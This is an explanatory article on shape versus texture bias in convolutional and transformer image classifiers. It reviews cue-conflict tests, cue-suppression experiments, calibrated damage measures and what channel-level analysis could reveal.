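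But a small patch can contain more than texture. BagNets identified flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by the text on the cover. They often identified the tench, a fish, by the fingers of the person holding it. A beak is local shape, so the success of BagNets is evidence that local information is enough to classify images, whether that information is texture or small contours.

Ordinary networks resemble BagNets to different degrees. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs by matching Gram matrices, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% on the originals to 79.4% on the scrambled versions. The test may favour VGG-16 because the scrambling preserves feature statistics from a closely related network.

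"Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet" compares masking parts of a photograph separately with masking them together. In a BagNet, the effects of masking well-separated parts add up, because no part affects how the network scores another. The effects also nearly add up in VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks combine distant parts more, so the case for treating a network as a counter of small patches is weaker for them.

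### Shape information that doesn't reach the answer

Hermann and colleagues looked for the causes of texture bias in training methods. Standard training uses random crops that can cover as little as 8% of the photograph. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur but none of the dog's outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

Distorting the colours of the training images, blurring them and adding noise also raised the shape bias. With all of these changes, together with larger crops and longer training, it reached 62.2%, though accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Replacing convolution with attention, which lets the network weight nearby positions according to their content, made little difference.

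They then tested what the hidden layers contain. They froze a ResNet-50 trained on central crops and trained a linear classifier to identify either the shape or the texture of the conflict images from its activations. At the last convolutional layer, the classifier identified the shape correctly 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The network's own answers matched the shape only 16.3% of the time.

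A classifier applied to AlexNet's convolutional layers identified shape more accurately than texture (77.9% against 65.6%), even though AlexNet's own answers favoured texture. A network's earlier layers can therefore contain information about shape even when its answers are biased towards texture.

The classifier did worse on shape after ResNet-50 averaged each activation map over the image, a step that discards position. In AlexNet, shape information declined in the fully connected layers near the output.

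### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues make three objections to the conflict test. The first is that its textures also contain colours and pieces of contour, so an answer counted as texture may be based on those instead. The second is that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture more space than the shape. The third is that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

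*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports the first objection. In that study, 88 people were asked to identify the cues in such images. Their agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If people can't agree on what a texture is, their failure to choose it is hard to interpret.

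The original paper has two controls relevant to the other two objections. In one, the experimenters filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias became weaker. This supports the objection about the background, although the experimenters warn that shape and texture are harder to separate in these images. In the other, they told people to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but people still showed a substantial shape bias. People evidently find shape hard to ignore, but this control doesn't test the effect of the icons.

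Kim and colleagues also criticise the scoring. A network that classifies 8% of images by shape and 2% by texture gets the same shape bias as one that classifies 80% by shape and 20% by texture. A rising score may therefore mean only that the network has become worse at recognising textures. Restricting the answers to a few categories can also turn a network's second- or third-ranked class into its answer. When Kim and colleagues counted only the top-ranked class among all ImageNet classes, convolutional networks classified an average of 4% of the images by shape and 21% by texture. In about three quarters of the images, the top-ranked class matched neither.

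### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened each cue separately in 800 ordinary photographs instead of making cues conflict. They used their coarse 3 × 3 shuffle to weaken global shape, the finer 6 × 6 shuffle to weaken local shape, and a bilateral filter to weaken texture. The filter smooths small variations but mostly preserves strong edges. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written names instead of icons. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

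| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and aren't inherently biased towards texture. Training again makes a large difference. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but the one with modern training kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was suppressed.

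The exact percentages depend on the scoring rule and the choice of photographs. An answer counted only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 0.5. Accepting the network's top choice instead raised the basic ResNet-50's result for local shape from 28% to 36%, but left the four conditions in the same order. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so they may have been unusually easy.

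In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average was 62% with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape suppressed. Local shape mattered more for 88% of the classes. Reliance on local shape was unusually low for some classes, including zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, for which a repeated pattern is a good clue.

### Preferring a cue and relying on it

A network can classify by texture whenever texture and shape conflict and still rely only on shape in ordinary photographs. Suppose a network scores three animals by adding points. Fur gives 3 points to both "cat" and "dog", elephant skin gives 3 points to "elephant", and a cat's shape gives 2 points to "cat".

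| Image | Cat | Dog | Elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | 5 | 3 | 0 | Cat |
| The same cat without texture | 2 | 0 | 0 | Cat |
| The same cat without shape | 3 | 3 | 0 | Cat or dog |
| Cat shape with elephant skin | 2 | 0 | 3 | Elephant |

This network's shape bias is zero on the conflict image because texture contributes more points than shape. Yet the network still classifies the ordinary photograph correctly without its texture. Without its shape, the network can only guess between cat and dog, because shape is the feature that distinguishes them.

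The two findings about ResNet-50 can therefore both be true, because shape bias measures which cue the network follows when shape and texture conflict, while suppression measures how much it relies on each cue when they agree. The example also suggests why reliance can depend on the task. If the only categories were cats and elephants, either cue alone would be enough for this network to tell them apart.

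The features a network relies on vary with the type of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on aerial photographs, smoothing the images reduced performance much more than it did for everyday objects. On several medical datasets, removing colour reduced performance the most.

### What the suppression test removes

Smoothing filters remove some shape along with texture. Burgert and colleagues scored how much texture and shape each operation preserves, with 1 for the original image. Gaussian blur reduced the texture score to 0.35 and the shape score to 0.66. The bilateral filter, which was used in the main experiment, reduced them to 0.52 and 0.80. Shuffling the 6 × 6 grid reduced the shape score to 0.18. The network may have lost more accuracy from shuffling partly because shuffling removed more of the shape than the bilateral filter removed of the texture.

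The formula caps the score at 1, so shuffling's score of exactly 1 does not show that it leaves texture untouched. The cuts between squares add sharp borders, and the cap hides any increase in fine detail they cause.

To measure the effect of these borders, Burgert and colleagues copied the lines from a shuffled image onto the original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. The borders therefore explain much of the loss, but not all of it. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the lines and 35% with shuffling, so the borders account for much less of its loss.

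Shuffling should also harm a network that ignores how patches are arranged, because it cuts through the patches. A 224 × 224 photograph contains 192 × 192 possible patches of 33 × 33 pixels. About 43% of them fit inside a single square after a 3 × 3 shuffle, but only about 2% do after a 6 × 6 shuffle. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches would therefore probably lose little accuracy from the coarse shuffle and much more from the fine one, as ResNet-50 did. The result is good evidence that ResNet-50 needs intact patches of roughly this size, but those patches may contain an ear, some fur or both.

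Blurring is also an imperfect test of reliance on texture. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs was more robust than the ordinary one to nearly every distortion except blur. On one benchmark, its error score for out-of-focus images was 88.8, compared with 74.7 for the ordinary network. If sensitivity to blur measured only reliance on texture, this network would seem to rely on texture more than the ordinary one, even though its training had made texture useless. The original paper suggests a more likely explanation, that the network relies on sharp edges.

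### Comparing equal amounts of damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for the unequal strength of the operations. They describe each image by the amount of detail at several scales and in different parts of the picture. They then find the directions in which these descriptions best separate the 16 categories, and calculate

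$$J=\frac{\text{spread between categories}}{\text{spread within categories}},\qquad \text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If an operation reduces $J$ from 2 to 1.5, the SDI is 0.25, meaning the categories are 25% less separable by this measure. Jiang and colleagues compared accuracy after different operations that had about the same SDI.

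Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to disrupt texture. To disrupt shape, they replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which warps the image smoothly but unevenly. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks did worse with blur than with distortion. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of the earlier finding.

Matching the damage doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the operations also changed. In a preliminary test with one fixed setting for each operation and no matching, four of the five networks did worse with blur than with distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with distortion. The switch from shuffling to warping probably accounts for much of the reversal, since warping a picture of a dog leaves the ears attached to the head and makes no cuts across the face.

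Distortion gave very low shape scores, but Jiang and colleagues themselves show that these scores drop sharply when an image shifts only five pixels sideways. A low score is therefore poor evidence that the distortion destroyed local shape.

Some of the separation that the index measures in the original images may also be accidental, because the index uses up to 512 numbers to describe each of only 800 images and measures the separation on the same images used to find the best directions. Almost any change to the images could then reduce it. Jiang and colleagues say that their conclusions depend on the operations, models, images and features they chose.

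Across these tests, ordinary convolutional networks lose accuracy when fine detail disappears and when an operation cuts up small pieces of an object. Which loss is larger depends on the operation, so the experiments don't yet establish a general ranking of texture and shape.

### Newer tests and newer networks

Kim and colleagues avoid both conflict and suppression by testing each cue separately. They chose ten groups of classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. They used photographs of these to make images with only the relevant cue. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of $1/r$ over the images, where $r$ is the rank of the correct answer among the network's answers. Ranks of 1 and 4 on two images, for example, give a sensitivity of 0.625.

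A standard ResNet-50's texture preference (its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of its texture and shape sensitivities) was 0.49 on the new images and 0.77 on the conflict images. The balanced result partly reflects the choice of classes, because Kim and colleagues picked classes with cues that people and networks could recognise. It also comes from comparing different objects, such as hourglasses and strawberries, so it can't be used to predict which cue would determine the classification of a single image containing both.

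Measuring sensitivity to shape and texture separately is still useful for comparing networks. Adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny deliberate changes to its input, seemed to increase shape preference strongly on the conflict images. On the new images, it caused no significant change in preference and didn't make the networks more sensitive to either cue.

Another test measures whether networks use the arrangement of parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses 72 pairs of images in which the same pieces form different animals, such as a bear and a rabbit. A network that only counted the pieces could not tell the two images apart. As a human baseline, people saw each image for three quarters of a second and chose from nine animals.

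Newer vision models generally depend less on any one cue. When local shape was suppressed, the CLIP transformer, which was trained on images paired with text, kept the same share of its accuracy as people did. Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in three versions of OpenCLIP and three of DINOv2, which are also large pretrained vision models. The conflict images had not shown a consistent preference in OpenCLIP.

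In the preliminary test by Jiang and colleagues, five transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy with blur, compared with 68% for five convolutional networks. Architecture can't be the only reason for the difference, because one transformer trained on ImageNet kept 73%, less than the convolutional EfficientNet. These results are for image classifiers and may not hold for chat models that accept pictures.

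### What the answers can reveal about a channel

If changing only the texture of an image changes a network's answer, some activations in every layer on the way to the output must depend on texture. But we can't tell from the answer which channels they are in, or whether any of those channels is selective for texture. A group of edge filters can distinguish two textures even if each filter also responds to the edge of a door.

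Texture-responsive channels in a layer are weak evidence that the network classifies by texture. InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, for example, use differences in texture to help find object boundaries. If a researcher blurs a photograph of a hummingbird against an out-of-focus background, the feathers look more like the background, and the detectors may respond less. Accuracy could then fall because the network can no longer find the bird's outline. In a test that suppresses texture, this drop would look like reliance on texture, even if the network had used texture only to recover the shape.

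Networks with opposite preferences may also have similar early layers. Training on repainted photographs switched ResNet-50's preference from texture to shape, but Islam and colleagues estimated that such training barely changed the shares of shape and texture in the early stages. Those averages could hide changes in single channels, but they provide no evidence that the early filters made the same switch.

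Ablation could test whether the channels that respond selectively to texture affect the network's answers. A researcher could remove them and show the network the cat with elephant skin again. If the answer changes to "cat", and removing the same number of other, equally active channels doesn't have this effect, the texture channels contribute to the network's preference for texture. The researcher would also need to repeat the test on ordinary photographs, because channels that affect the answer when shape and texture conflict may make no difference when the two agree.
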